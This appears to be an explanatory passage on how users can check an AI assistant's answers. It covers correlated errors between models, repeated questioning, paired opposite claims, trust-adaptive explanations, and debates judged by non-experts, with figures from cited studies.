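As with Goldman's human experts, a second model's agreement is weaker evidence if the two tend to make the same mistakes. For two models that answer yes-or-no questions, let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be their error rates and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often both are wrong:

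P(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.5% of questions. That rises to 5% if the weaker model also makes every mistake the better one makes.

Suppose a user asks the model with the 10% error rate and then gets the same answer from the other. If the two models' errors are independent, the chance that the answer is wrong falls to 0.6%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, it falls to 2.7%, and if their errors overlap as much as possible, it falls to 5.3%.

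Disagreement between the two models can be more useful, because it shows users which answers to take to a professional even if they don't know which model is weaker. With the correlation of 0.3, the models disagree on about 10% of questions, and the weaker one is wrong in three quarters of those cases.

Correlations of this size are realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on pairs of opposite claims, so half the claims were false. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers read the models' judgments from their internal activity. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers read the activity another way. Each model's accuracy therefore matters at least as much as whether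 the models come from different companies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Better assistants make fewer mistakes, but checking one's answer against another's may be less likely to expose the mistakes that remain.

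Asking the same assistant again is weaker still. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed experiments that put each question to a model 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a hard science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% overall, so this consistency meant very little. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were at graduate level, but any model can repeat a wrong answer because it has the same misconception every time.

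A better way to question an assistant twice is to ask it about two opposite claims, like the pairs from Gorbett and colleagues. A tenant could ask in one conversation whether a verbal promise about a dog overrides the lease, and in another whether the lease overrides the promise. If the assistant says yes to both, one of its answers must be wrong. The tenant can see this without knowing any law, but can't tell which answer is wrong. The test also won't catch an assistant that supports the same wrong claim in both conversations.

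Every source the user can reach may share some errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong, and on one question they all gave the same wrong answer. Asking a 38th model might only have made a user more confident in a wrong answer. If no available check can catch an error, the best remaining option is to limit the harm it would do. For example, a tenant who thinks they can leave early could ask the landlord to confirm this in writing before booking the removal van.

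### Help that changes with the user's trust

People often don't check an answer when checking would help, so designers have tried to prompt them. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested an assistant that adapted its behaviour to how much the user trusted it. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written cases. The study used a judge-advisor design with 30 rounds. After each round, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

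Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The adaptive assistant gave reasons for its answer when the user's trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. When trust was high, the reasons for doubt reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Supporting reasons had similar benefits when trust was low. Giving explanations every time was less effective, possibly because users stopped examining them closely.

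In the same study, a simple required check reduced overreliance. When trust was high, laypeople had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before making their choice. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low. However, the participants who waited had some knowledge to draw on, since laypeople got 67% of these questions right without help. A tenant who knows nothing about verbal promises in leases may gain little from a ten-second pause.

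Most of these experiments used a simulated AI, but one used Llama 3.1, a small language model that was already old by 2026. When trust was very low or very high, accuracy was 58.4% without the adaptive help and 67.8% with it. Each group had only 30 people.

Such a system would be difficult to use outside the laboratory. It needs an estimate of how much the user trusts it, and the estimates Srinivasan and Thomason inferred from the interaction correlated only moderately with people's own ratings. Users would also seldom get the feedback that participants received after every question.

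Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user. The better version of the simulated AI was right 71% of the time, so laypeople who were right 67% of the time had little to gain from always following it. But if an assistant is right 95% of the time, giving users reasons to doubt it could easily make them overturn more right answers than wrong ones.

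### Debates before a non-expert judge

Another proposal is to have two models argue for opposite answers and let a non-expert decide. The non-expert may not notice a weak argument, but the opposing model is instructed to point it out.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested human judges on questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after questioning a single model that argued for one answer, and 88% after a debate between models. The models had the story, and software marked which of their quotations really came from it, so the judges had some reliable evidence.

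The gains were smaller when people judged factual claims about the world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge claims about the disease. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, debate mainly helped them keep their right answers. They switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

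Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used newer models and less familiar topics, such as the dangers of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though guessing would give 50%. A single adviser produced no gain. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

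Using another model as the judge isn't dependable. When no beliefs were planted in advance, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

In these comparisons, the researchers had the single adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes it look worse than an ordinary assistant would. Suppose a user picks the right side of a debate 70% of the time, regardless of which side that is, and the assistant is right 90% of the time. The user will do better by accepting all the assistant's answers than by following their own verdict after each debate.

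The verdict can still be useful evidence. If this judge decides against the assistant, the chance that the assistant's answer is right falls from 90% to about 79%. The user shouldn't switch to the other answer, but if much depends on being right, they have more reason to pay for a professional's opinion.
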